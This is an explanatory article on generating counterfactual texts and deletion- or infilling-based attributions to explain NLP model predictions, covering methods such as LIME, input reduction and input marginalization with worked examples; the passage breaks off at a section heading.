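# Generating fluent counterfactual text with language models to explain model behaviour

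## What a counterfactual text is and what it explains

A counterfactual text is a changed version of an existing text, written to learn how a model's output depends on the part that changed. Researchers in natural language processing use such texts to explain models whose internal calculations are too large for anyone to follow. Take a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and give it this one:

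*The plot is thin but the acting is truly wonderful.*

To find out why the program returns "positive", a researcher can replace *wonderful* with *dreadful* and submit the review again. If the answer turns negative, the praise for the acting mattered; otherwise, the program is reacting to something else in the sentence.

The explained model *f* is the model whose behaviour is in question, here the review classifier. The original text is *x*, and the generator is the language model that writes the counterfactual *c*. The generator and the explained model are often separate systems, but they can be the same. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a large language model (LLM) labels a text, makes a small edit intended to flip its own label, and then labels the edited version afresh.

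The output *f(x)* can be a whole document rather than a label, as when the explained model is a chatbot. Its answer may also differ between runs, so an edit can appear to change the answer when rerunning the model would have done the same. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, therefore apply a classifier to the chatbot's answers and ask how the prompt changes the probability of, for example, a toxic one. Similarly, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses 30 responses in its evaluation data to estimate how often a behaviour occurs.

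### The nearest text with a different answer

Most of the literature starts from an optimisation problem. The explained model gives *x* the label *y*, and the researcher names a target label *y′*. The task is to find

c\* = argmin d(x, c) over all texts c, subject to f(c) = y′

where *d* is some measure of distance between two texts. In words: among all the texts that *f* would label *y′*, take the one closest to the original. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, state the problem this way and collect 66 studies of how to solve it. Gilo and Markovitch (2024), in *A General Search-Based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, add two conditions: *c* must belong to the same domain as *x*, so that a film review stays a film review, and *f* must give the target label a probability above a chosen threshold. One of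 their results turns "this beautifully animated epic is never dull" into the same sentence with *entertaining* as its last word. The explanation is then simply the statement that, with this change, the label would have been negative.

The formulation comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who were writing about European data protection law and had no particular interest in text. Their standard case is a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant earning £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. Knowing this, the applicant can understand the refusal, contest it or plan for the next application, all without seeing inside the model. The idea of a "closest possible world" has a long history in philosophy. To compute one, Wachter and colleagues hold the model's weights fixed and search over inputs *x′* for the smallest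 value of

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises outputs that miss the target, and the second penalises distance from the original. λ is raised step by step until the output is close enough to *y′*.

For text, the idea is slightly older. Wachter and colleagues point to earlier work by David Martens and Foster Provost, who looked for words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a web page "adult". Goethals and colleagues, who include Provost, call this the original counterfactual explanation method. It treated a page as an unordered set of words, so it did not check whether the remaining words still formed sentences.

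A counterfactual text explains why a model gave one output rather than another. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) illustrates this with a reading test that asks how Ann and her children will travel. The model reads a letter that mentions meeting Ann at the station, and it answers "by train". If the letter is edited to mention meeting Ann at her home "on foot", the model answers "on foot". Explaining why it did not answer "by car" would require a different edit. An attribution, which scores each word for its contribution to the output, can mark *station* as important but does not show what would have produced another answer.

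### Searching for a flip and switching an attribute

Researchers also use counterfactual texts for a rather different experiment. In the search for a flip, they fix the output they want and look for the smallest edit that produces it. In an attribute switch, they fix the edit and look at what happens to the output. They pick one property of the text, the target attribute, change it, hold everything else as constant as they can, and calculate

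effect = f(c) − f(x)

Suppose *f* gives the film review a 0.92 probability of being positive. Rewriting the review to call the acting bad lowers this to 0.08, an effect of −0.84. Rewriting the original to call the plot rich raises the probability to 0.97, an effect of +0.05. In this invented example, the acting affects the prediction far more than the plot does. The second rewrite is informative even though the predicted label doesn't change, and an effect of zero would be informative too. The mean effect over many texts is called an average treatment effect, a term from medical trials.

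*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset of restaurant reviews for this purpose. In a simplified example, the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" has an overall rating of four stars out of five. Changing the lobster to terrible lowers the rating to two, and changing the waiter to friendly raises it to five. Crowd workers wrote the edits in the actual dataset. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) instead prompt an LLM to change one concept and leave alone the others that could distort the comparison.

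The two experiments support different conclusions. Wachter and colleagues point out that if the nearest counterfactual for a rejected applicant changes the applicant's race, the decision depends on race, but if it leaves race unchanged, the decision may still depend on race, because the search finds only some of the attributes that matter. Similarly, flipping the prediction for the film review by changing *wonderful* does not rule out that *f* also reacts to *plot* or to the length of the sentence. Testing whether a particular attribute matters requires changing it. Research on fairness does this by changing a person's race or sex and requiring the decision to stay the same.

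### Validity, minimality, fluency and diversity

Suppose a generator receives the ten-word review with the target label "negative" and returns four candidates. The labels in the last column are invented.

| Candidate | Word edits | Edits ÷ 10 | Output of f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. The plot is thin but the acting is truly dreadful. | 1 | 0.1 | negative |
| B. The plot is thin and the acting is truly dreadful. | 2 | 0.2 | negative |
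| C. The plot is thin but the acting is fairly good. | 2 | 0.2 | positive |
| D. The plot is thin and the acting is no better. | 3 | 0.3 | negative |

Validity is success in reaching the target label. Its usual measure is the flip rate over *N* counterfactuals:

flip rate = (number of i for which f(cᵢ) = yᵢ′) / N

Three of the four candidates turn the output negative, so the flip rate is 3/4 = 0.75. In published experiments, *N* normally covers hundreds or thousands of different originals.

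Minimality concerns how little of the original the edit changes. Ross and colleagues use the word-level Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, and divide by the length of the original:

normalised edit distance = Lev(x, c) / |x|

Candidate D replaces *but* with *and*, *truly* with *no*, and *wonderful* with *better*, so it scores 3/10. Deleting only *truly* would score 1/10. Ross and colleagues describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, but it can exceed 1. For example, replacing all ten words with twelve new ones gives 1.2.

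Candidate A scores best on these two measures, but it is the worst English in the table, since *but* now joins two complaints as if they contrasted. Fluency, the third property, is how natural and grammatical a text is for its kind. It matters partly for readability, and partly because the explained model learned from ordinary reviews, so its output on a text unlike them may have little to do with the word the researcher meant to test. Candidate B changes one more word but removes this doubt about the cause of the output, so in this case the nearest text is not the best. Various automatic scores exist for fluency and preserved meaning, usually computed with another language model.

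Diversity is a property of a set of counterfactuals for the same original, and a common measure is the average distance between pairs. A and B differ in one word, B and D in two, and A and D in three, for an average of two. Wachter and colleagues favour offering several counterfactuals because the nearest may require changing something the person cannot change. With text, diverse edits are useful because they test different behaviours of *f*. A and B show that *f* responds to a harsh adjective. D has no such adjective, so its flip is some evidence that *f* can handle a comparison.

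These aims conflict. Wang and colleagues observe that keeping edits closer to the original typically lowers the flip rate, which makes it hard to say which method is best overall.

### Adversarial examples and style transfer

An adversarial example is also a small change that alters a model's output, but it is meant to fool the model. If replacing *wonderful* with *marvellous* made the classifier label the review negative, every reader would still see praise. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two by saying that a counterfactual should ideally change the human judgement along with the model's. That requirement suits people who want new training examples with correct labels. It seems too strict for explanation, where an edit that changes the model's output but no reader's judgement may be the most useful finding, because it exposes a cue that the model should not be using.

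Adversarial examples and counterfactuals are computed in much the same way. Wachter and colleagues call the smallest image change that fools a classifier "a counterfactual by a different name". They caution, however, that such altered images seem to lie just outside the space of real images, so the changed input is close to the original but is not a possible world. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) distinguish the methods by the question each one answers. Adversarial examples are used to find what would break the model's prediction, while counterfactuals are used to find what the model treats as a valid opposite of the input.

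Style transfer rewrites a text to fit a style, and the change need not be small. A formal version of the review might be *Though slight in plot, the film boasts performances of real distinction*. This is successful style transfer, but it is nearly useless as a counterfactual for the classifier, because if the output changed, any of the many differences could be responsible. In some style transfer studies the edits must be minimal, and Wang and colleagues count those studies as counterfactual generation.

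### Counterfactuals written by hand

People wrote the first large collections of counterfactual text. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) showed each of 2,500 film reviews to two crowd workers and asked them to make the opposite label apply, keep the document coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Some workers swapped adjectives. Others put scare quotes around praise to make it sarcastic, or changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". In pilot tests, revising a review took about five minutes, and revising a sentence from a companion task on logical inference took about four. Workers were paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per verification, which is where later papers get their figure of roughly $0.80.

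Careful people following the same instructions do not converge on one minimal edit. When Kaushik and colleagues compared the places that two workers had edited in the same review, the overlap averaged 25.5%, falling from 41.6% in the shortest reviews to 16.2% in the longest. A counterfactual that is valid for human readers can also fail to change the prediction of the model being explained. The workers aimed at the label that a reader would give, but a recurrent neural network trained on the original reviews often disagreed with that label. Its accuracy was 79.3% on the original reviews and 55.7% on the revised ones.

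### How a language model supplies the words

At five minutes each, hand-written edits are too slow for routine use, and language models now do most of the writing. A masked language model fills gaps in a text and leaves the other words unchanged. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how BERT, the best-known example, is trained. The procedure selects 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage, hides most of them, and adjusts the model until it assigns high probability to the originals. To fill the gap in *The plot is thin \_\_\_ the acting is truly wonderful*, the model computes a vector for the empty position from the words on both sides, then converts it into a raw score, or logit, for each of the 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the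 total. Between *thin* and *wonderful*, *but* should be much more probable than *and*. If *dreadful* replaced *wonderful*, the order should reverse.

An autoregressive model, the type behind today's chatbots, has only the words so far to go on. Stanford University lecture slides divide its work into two steps: compute the probability of each possible next token given the preceding ones, then draw one at random according to those probabilities. The model appends that token and repeats. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how adventurous the draw is. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* slides define it by dividing each logit *z* by *T* before the softmax:

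P(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(w′)/T)

If only three words can follow *the acting is truly*, and *wonderful*, *good* and *dreadful* have logits 3, 2 and 1, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probability of *dreadful* falls to 0.02 at T = 0.5 and rises to 0.19 at T = 2. Many systems also exclude the least likely words. At T = 1, nucleus sampling with a limit of 0.9 would keep *wonderful* and *good*, which together pass 0.9, and would never produce *dreadful*, the only one of the three that makes the review negative. To get *dreadful*, the user has to change the preceding words, usually by putting the review and an instruction to make it negative before the text to be generated. The model then regenerates the whole sentence from its first token, and only the instruction keeps *The plot is thin* from changing too.

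## Why a table is easy to perturb and a sentence is not

Suppose the model being explained estimates a person's income from two columns of a table, age and education. Each column has a fixed list of values. A researcher can raise the age, leave the education unchanged, and state the size of the change as a number. With a film review, it is difficult to change one feature, leave the others unchanged, or measure the size of the change.

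### A table that a researcher can query in full

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, built such a table to study how language models explain their own decisions. It combines every age from 17 to 96 with 24 levels of education, giving 80 × 24 = 1,920 rows. They turned each row into a short description and asked a model whether the person earned more than $50,000. This gave them the model's answer to every possible input, so they only had to search the table to find the nearest counterfactual for any row.

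"Nearest" has a definite meaning here. Gower's distance divides the change in each column by that column's range, then averages over the *p* columns:

d(x, c) = (1/p) Σₖ |xₖ − cₖ| / rangeₖ

Making someone ten years older and raising their education by two levels changes their row by a distance of (10/79 + 2/23)/2 ≈ 0.11, about a tenth of the maximum. Some rows in the table are implausible, such as a 17-year-old with a bachelor's degree, and the model's output for such a row may mean little. But with only two columns, these rows are easy to find and leave out.

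### Counting the edits to a sentence

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) uses film-review sentences of about 20 tokens and BERT, whose vocabulary has 30,522 tokens. Replacing one token in a 20-token sentence allows 20 × 30,521 = 610,420 different results. Replacing two allows 190 pairs of positions × 30,521², or about 1.8 × 10¹¹. At a thousand queries a second, testing all the single replacements would take about ten minutes, and testing all the double ones would take more than five years. These counts exclude insertions, such as adding the word *not*.

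Replacing tokens in a sentence at random nearly always produces ungrammatical or meaningless text. In the example review, replacing *wonderful* with most other tokens gives something like *the acting is truly Thursday*. Only a tiny fraction of the possible edits are useful, and the vocabulary list doesn't show which ones.

Allowing only deletions makes the space much smaller, though still large. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, point out that a text of *b* words has 2ᵇ subsets to check, or about a million for 20 words. Their method, FRED, instead uses a random sample of about 3,000 altered texts.

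### Grammar, meaning and distance

Faster hardware would ease the counting problem, but grammar would still make words depend on each other. In *The actor knows his lines*, changing *actor* to *actors* also requires changing *knows* to *know* and *his* to *their*. An edit meant to change only the number of actors therefore also removes *his*, the only word that gave the actor's gender. In a table, raising the age never forces a change in the education column.

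Replacing words only with others of the same part of speech can still produce incoherent text. FRED swaps words for random ones of the same part of speech and, where the word carries a sentiment, of the opposite sentiment. One of its samples from the restaurant review "poor drinks, decent food, great service" is "Poor seats bad boost great house", which replaces nouns with nouns but no longer reads like a restaurant review.

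The meaning of a sentence is also hard to locate. *I checked my watch twice in the first ten minutes and not once after that* is praise for most of a film, but it contains no word of praise, and it has no equivalent of a table cell labelled "sentiment" that could be changed. The judgement depends on *twice*, *first*, *not once* and *after*, and on the reader knowing why people look at their watches in a cinema, so reversing it means rewriting most of the sentence.

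The remaining obstacle is measuring the distance between sentences. Inserting *not* before *truly wonderful* reverses the verdict on the acting with a single edit, while *A slight story, superbly performed* keeps the verdict but replaces almost every word. Word-level edit distance therefore places the reversal much closer to the original. An alternative is to compare embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents words or sentences. But Nguyen, Michels and colleagues report in *NOMATTERXAI* that in one common set of word embeddings, *Monday* and *Tuesday* are 0.4 apart, *republicans* and *democrats* 1.3, and *pretty* and *ugly* 3.9, although a reader would see each swap as exchanging one member of a category for another.

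The choice of distance measure can change a study's results considerably. Mayne and colleagues measured how far a model's edits to descriptions of houses overshot the nearest counterfactual, as a share of the largest distance in the data. The average overshoot was between 0.10 and 0.14 under three measures computed from the numbers in the table, and 0.58 under one computed from sentence embeddings.

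### Why a gradient step does not land on a word

With numerical inputs, a program can avoid trying every candidate by following the gradient of *f* in small steps. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input changes the output fastest. The program might raise an applicant's income from £30,000 to £30,400 and so on until the bank's answer changes. Neural text models are also differentiable, and Wang and colleagues describe methods that apply the same procedure to sentences.

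Sentences are hard to perturb because words occupy isolated points in embedding space. Imagine embeddings of only two numbers, with *wonderful* at (2.0, 1.0), *marvellous* at (1.8, 1.2) and *dreadful* at (−2.0, 1.0). If the gradient points left, a step of 0.5 from *wonderful* lands at (1.5, 1.0). The model can compute an output for that point, perhaps even the target label, but no word is there. Rounding to the nearest word gives *marvellous*, a synonym. Reaching *dreadful* takes a step of 4.0, and the gradient at *wonderful* poorly predicts how *f* behaves that far away.

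No single step length works for every word either. In the embeddings that Nguyen and colleagues examined, a step of 1 is much longer than the distance from *Monday* to *Tuesday*, but only a quarter of the distance from *pretty* to *ugly*. Gradients are still useful for choosing which word to change, but much less useful for choosing its replacement.

### LIME

Deleting words avoids the need to choose replacements. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which deletes random words from a text many times, records the explained model's outputs, and fits a simple linear formula to them. The formula's coefficients are the attribution.

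Take the review *The plot is thin but the acting is truly wonderful*. Ignoring capitals, it has eight distinct words. LIME represents each altered version as a binary mask, with 1 for a word that stays and 0 for one that goes:

| the | plot | is | thin | but | acting | truly | wonderful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Deleting a word removes all its occurrences, so this mask produces *The thin the acting wonderful*. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the standard software draws such masks. The software picks the number of words to delete at random, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then picks the words. With eight words, it deletes 4.5 on average, so a typical sample has lost about half the text. By default, LIME draws 5,000 samples.

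Samples closer to the original count for more. With *s* of *d* distinct words deleted, the weight is

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν²)

where the bandwidth ν, 0.25 by default, controls how fast the weight falls. In the example, deleting one word gives a weight of 0.97, deleting four gives 0.50, and deleting seven gives 0.04. LIME then looks for the linear formula g(z′) = w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼz′ⱼ that minimises

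L = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

where *z* is the altered text and *z′* its mask. Suppose *f* gives *The thin the acting wonderful* a 0.85 probability of being positive, and the current coefficients are 0.30 for the constant *w₀*, 0.50 for *wonderful*, 0.05 for *acting*, −0.15 for *thin* and zero for *the*. The formula predicts 0.70, so this sample adds 0.50 × 0.15² ≈ 0.011 to the loss. The fitting procedure adjusts the coefficients to make the total over all samples as small as possible. (The software also adds a small penalty on large coefficients, which matters little with 5,000 samples.) A final coefficient of 0.50 for *wonderful* would mean that, near this review, the word's presence raises the positive probability by about half.

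LIME can expose real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as *Posting*, which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them about atheism. Mardaoui and Garreau also proved that LIME gives sensible coefficients for linear models and simple decision trees. But these classifiers use word counts and ignore word order, so the broken grammar that deletion causes does not affect them. The proof does not cover models like BERT, which do use word order.

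The distance problem recurs here, because the weights depend on ν and nobody has a principled way to choose it. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the coefficient of the word *came* was negative at ν ≈ 0.1 and positive above 0.2, although the text and the model stayed the same.

### Input reduction

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the usual objection to deletion with a review shortened from "The movie was bad" to "movie bad". LIME fits its formula to the explained model's outputs on such fragments, and those outputs are unreliable. The best-known demonstration of how strange they can be is *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018).

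Their method, input reduction, starts from the leave-one-out score, the simplest deletion-based attribution:

importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

At each step the procedure removes a word with a low score, using gradients to approximate the score quickly. It stops when any further removal would change the prediction. If the scores measure how much each word matters to the prediction, the remaining words should be the ones that justify the answer.

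A reading-comprehension model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a passage, with confidence 0.78. Input reduction, which removes words without changing the model's answer, cut the question to the single word "did", and the model's confidence rose to 0.91. Feng and colleagues repeated this on three tasks: reading comprehension, questions about images, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The shortened inputs averaged 2.3, 2.3 and 1.5 words, respectively. When crowd workers answered the shortened questions, their score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on reading comprehension and from 76.1% to 40.6% on images.

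In another example of a reduction going wrong, a passage says where two American football teams practised, and the question is where the Broncos did. The procedure first removes *Broncos*. Nobody could now tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence stays at about 0.9. Feng and colleagues argue that the low score for *Broncos* is correct, since this model did not need the word, and that the fault is in the model. That seems right for the first deletion, but by the time only "did" remains, it is much less clear that the output reveals anything about how the model handled the original question.

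Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because models aren't ordinarily trained to lower their confidence on nonsense. They trained the models further to be uncertain on reduced inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed, and the average length of the reduced reading-comprehension questions rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words. After this training, the Tesla question could be reduced only to "spend Astor money on ?", at confidence 0.52.

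A model with a different architecture gave the same prediction as the original for 81.3% of 150 nonsensical reduced inputs from the sentence-comparison task. The two models had probably learned the same shortcuts from the same data, so even such a fragment may contain a real cue.

### The out-of-distribution problem

Deleting words from a sentence removes information, but it can also make the text unlike anything in the training data, and either could change the model's output. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that this is a problem because people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data about the deleted words. On out-of-distribution text, the output depends partly on things that no one intends an explanation to convey, such as the random numbers that initialised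 the network. They find the more familiar objection, that the cause of the change is unclear, too weak, because for one particular trained model, removing the words certainly caused the change.

The simplest case is a version of BERT trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To score *wonderful*, a researcher replaces it with BERT's placeholder for a hidden word and subtracts the new output from the original. The classifier's training data never contained the placeholder alone, so the number subtracted from every word's output is close to arbitrary.

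To measure the effect on real tasks, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, varying only the random seed. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, using five methods, and took the loss of accuracy as a proxy for how unfamiliar the result was to the model. Each method removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. Accuracy fell least when they inserted the placeholder or left the words in place but blocked the model's access to them. On film reviews, replacing embeddings with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than the placeholder did. Closing the gap, as LIME's deletions do, lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking access did.

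Their remedy is to train the explained model on mutilated texts as well as whole ones. This lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on mutilated text by up to 22.9 points. A common test of explanations removes the words they mark as important and measures how far the model's confidence falls. On a set of yes-or-no questions, explanations found by one search method scored 55.8 points with ordinary models and 31.6 with the retrained ones. Much of the original score may therefore have come from the strangeness of the mutilated text. The comparison is imperfect because retraining produces a different model, one trained on fragments. For the same reason, the remedy doesn't help explain a commercial chatbot as it stands.

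### Deleted and scrambled words in current models

Today's large models were trained on far more varied text than BERT, including search queries, notes and hurried messages, so fragments may differ less from their training data. Several recent studies of prompts and their costs are relevant here, although they did not test attributions.

Large models tolerate a lot of deletion. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) applied a pruning procedure much like input reduction to natural prompts averaging 39 tokens, and removed 61% of the tokens on average without changing the model's continuation. But the order of the remaining tokens still mattered. Shuffling them produced a continuation that had almost nothing in common with the old one, scoring 0.02 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1.

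*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports a similar figure for prompts that contain worked examples. On average, 65% of the characters could be deleted without changing the content of the output. Larger models usually tolerated more deletion, and the figure ranged from 38% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87% for Llama-3.3-70B. These prompts are repetitive, so some of this tolerance reflects sensible use of redundant text. Still, an unchanged output is weak evidence that the deleted words played no part in the original answer, as the 2018 example of the question "did" showed.

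Deletion does more damage when the input is a compact question. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (*CAVEWOMAN*, 2026) removed whole classes of words from questions in mathematics, science, reading and common sense, then gave the shortened questions to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The mildest level drops words such as *the*, *of*, *and* and *must*. Stricter levels keep only nouns, verbs and numbers, then only nouns and numbers, then only the first 15 of those. Accuracy fell as the levels became stricter, in the worst cases to single digits. Even the mildest level changed how the models answered. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, received about 16 fewer tokens per question and wrote about 13 more.

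Some of this loss reflects missing information, since a mathematics problem without its verbs may have no answer. Adeyemi and colleagues also cut the maximum reply length from 400 tokens to 20 across the levels, which must account for part of the fall at the strictest level. The longer replies matter more to anyone who uses deletion to explain a chatbot. If removing *the* and *of* makes an answer longer, a researcher who scores whole answers will attribute the effect to those words when it comes from the broken style of the question.

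Scrambling the letters inside words is a milder perturbation. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti (2025) trained versions of BERT from scratch on normal and on scrambled Wikipedia text, and found that scrambling reduced performance less than expected. Few English words become identical when the order of their inner letters is ignored, and pairs that do, such as *form* and *from*, appear in very different contexts. This fits the argument by Hase and colleagues that text which looks broken to a person need not be out-of-distribution for a model trained on it.

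A model's output can also depend on text in ways that no reader would predict. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) describes a search for prompts that are unrelated to the task but still steer models, for instance towards the first option in a multiple-choice test or towards even numbers in mathematics. Because the search looked specifically for such prompts, its results give little evidence of how often random leftover fragments have a similar effect, but they do make it unsafe to assume that those fragments are neutral.

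### How much the problem matters

The best evidence that researchers have overstated the problem comes from Pham and colleagues, who measured how much accuracy a BERT classifier lost on three datasets when they deleted a single token, and how much it lost on LIME's samples.

| Points of accuracy lost | Film reviews | Sentence comparison | Long passages with questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
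| LIME's deletions | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

Deleting a single word hardly disturbs the classifier, so Pham and colleagues found no evidence that filling the gap with a fluent word gives better attributions than leave-one-out. For a quick check of one word, deletion takes little compute and is probably good enough, provided that the rest of the sentence keeps its meaning. Removing *not* from *not bad*, for example, leaves good English but changes the meaning in a way the researcher did not intend.

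The classifier loses accuracy on LIME's half-deleted samples partly because evidence is missing, but unfamiliarity should also do the most harm on such text. Filling the gaps with words from BERT gave LIME a small, consistent advantage when Pham and colleagues deleted the top-scoring words and retrained the classifier. It did not bring LIME's attributions closer to the words that people had marked as important. Longer text helps little, since LIME's deletions still lowered accuracy by 17.9 points on the long passages, which averaged about 299 tokens.

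## Filling masked words with a language model

Deleting a word leaves a gap, and the simplest repair is to fill it with another plausible word. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, illustrate the problem with a hypothetical sentiment classifier that treats every ungrammatical text as negative. It labels "It's a masterpiece" positive, but the label turns negative when a researcher deletes *masterpiece*. Deleting *a* would probably have the same effect, so every word of a positive review looks important and no word of a negative review does. Replacing *masterpiece* with *classic* or *failure* keeps the sentence grammatical, so the output changes only if the classifier responds to the new word.

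### Input marginalization

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, proposed essentially the same calculation in the same year and gave it the name that later papers use. Where leave-one-out subtracts the output on the shortened text, input marginalization subtracts the average output over the words that could fill the gap:

f(x₋ᵢ) ≈ Σ_w p(w | x₋ᵢ) · f(x₋ᵢ, w)

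aᵢ = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ)

Here *x₋ᵢ* is the text with word *i* masked, *p(w | x₋ᵢ)* is the probability that BERT assigns to the word *w* in that position, and *f(x₋ᵢ, w)* is the explained model's output with *w* in place. To score *wonderful* in *The plot is thin but the acting is truly wonderful*, a program masks the word, reads off BERT's probabilities, submits the review once for each candidate, and averages the outputs using the probabilities as weights. With three candidates and invented numbers:

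| Word in the gap | Probability from BERT | Output of f | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| good | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.440 |
| wonderful | 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.276 |
| bad | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The output on the original review is 0.92 and the average is 0.736, so the attribution of *wonderful* is 0.184. The average includes the original word, weighted like any other candidate. BERT gives most of the weight to words of praise, because praise is likely when *but* follows a complaint. The attribution is therefore small, even though replacing *wonderful* with *bad* would cut the output to 0.10.

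Harbecke and Alt subtract probabilities, as above. Kim and colleagues first convert them to log odds, log₂(p/(1 − p)), which enlarges differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. On that scale, the attribution of *wonderful* is 2.04, and a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.98 is a change of about one unit.

One of their examples is the comma after *clearly* in "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates 0.979 positive. Replacing the comma with a padding symbol, a standard way of erasing a token, lowers the output to 0.890, so the comma seems to matter. Replacing it with *a*, one of BERT's candidates, leaves the output at 0.977. Another candidate, *not*, lowers the output to 0.457, but BERT assigns it a probability of only 0.002, so it barely changes the weighted average.

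The full sum needs 30,522 queries for every word in the text. Kim and colleagues therefore drop candidates with a probability below 0.00001 and rescale the rest. This leaves 791 candidates on average, and the resulting scores have a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the full calculation. A cut-off of 0.001 leaves 33 candidates and lowers the correlation to 0.993. The method can also replace two words at once by multiplying the probability of the first replacement by the probability of the second given the first, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

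### What the average measures

Harbecke and Alt interpret the score as the value of the information that a word adds for the model, which differs from the effect of deleting the word. In one of their examples, a version of RoBERTa correctly labels "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. *Forced* gets a high score from infilling but not from deletion. In 100 draws, BERT's replacements for it included *warm*, *beautiful* and *wonderful*, each of which cut the probability of a negative label to below 0.001. Other replacements, such as *old* and *cold*, left the probability at about 1.

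Deleting *forced* changes little, presumably because *condescending* is enough for a negative label. Infilling gives *forced* a large score because a word of praise in its place would have outweighed *condescending*. Both results are correct, but the infilling score depends as much on the possible replacements as on the original word.

The two kinds of score often disagree. Harbecke and Alt correlated them within each sentence and found averages of 0.60 on sentence comparison, 0.52 on film reviews and 0.25 on CoLA, where the classifier judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The low figure for CoLA makes sense because deleting a word often changes the correct answer. These correlations do not show which method is better, and Harbecke and Alt say their experiments are not exhaustive.

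The attribution scores also depend on the language model that fills the masks. Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, which made it better at predicting the vocabulary of reviews. In one example, the attributions of *film* and *movie* fell from 0.256 and 0.631 to 0.007 and 0.321, although the classifier being explained had not changed. The new scores look more sensible, but they partly reflect BERT as well as the classifier.

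### Tests that share the method's replacement step

Kim and colleagues tested their attributions by replacing the highest-scoring words of a sentence one after another, up to 20% of the sentence, and plotting the classifier's confidence. If the attributions are good, confidence should fall quickly, so the area under the curve should be small. Across 700 film-review sentences, the area was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for replacing words with an "unknown word" symbol and 0.528 for replacing them with padding.

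Pham and colleagues objected that BERT supplied the replacement words in both the method and the test. They reproduced the result, then added a second version of the test that deletes the words and a further baseline that simply deletes a word and closes the gap. In this table of areas, lower is better:

| Data and test | Input marginalization | Leave-one-out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews (SST-2), words deleted | 0.4732 | 0.4241 |
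| Film reviews (SST-2), words replaced by BERT | 0.4922 | 0.5065 |
| Sentence comparison (e-SNLI), words deleted | 0.3912 | 0.2506 |
| Sentence comparison (e-SNLI), words replaced by BERT | 0.2816 | 0.3328 |

Each method scores best on the test that uses its own replacement step. This is to be expected, because a method that ranks words by how far the output falls when BERT replaces them will tend to rank highly the words that cause a large fall. On film reviews, the same method still scored best when Pham and colleagues used RoBERTa to fill the gaps. They note that the same bias can affect other common tests, including comprehensiveness (the fall in confidence after removing the marked words) and sufficiency (the fall after keeping only those words).

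More recent work on larger models also finds that the replacement step matters. *ICE* (2026), a framework for evaluating attributions, compares deleting words with filling the gaps from retrieved text. Switching from deletion to infilling raised GPT-2's faithfulness score on Hindi from 65.4% to 68.8%, but lowered Llama 3.1's to 35.1% on Hindi and 37.3% on Chinese, which the framework classes as "anti-faithful". A faithfulness score therefore means little unless researchers also report how they removed the words.

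### Four further tests

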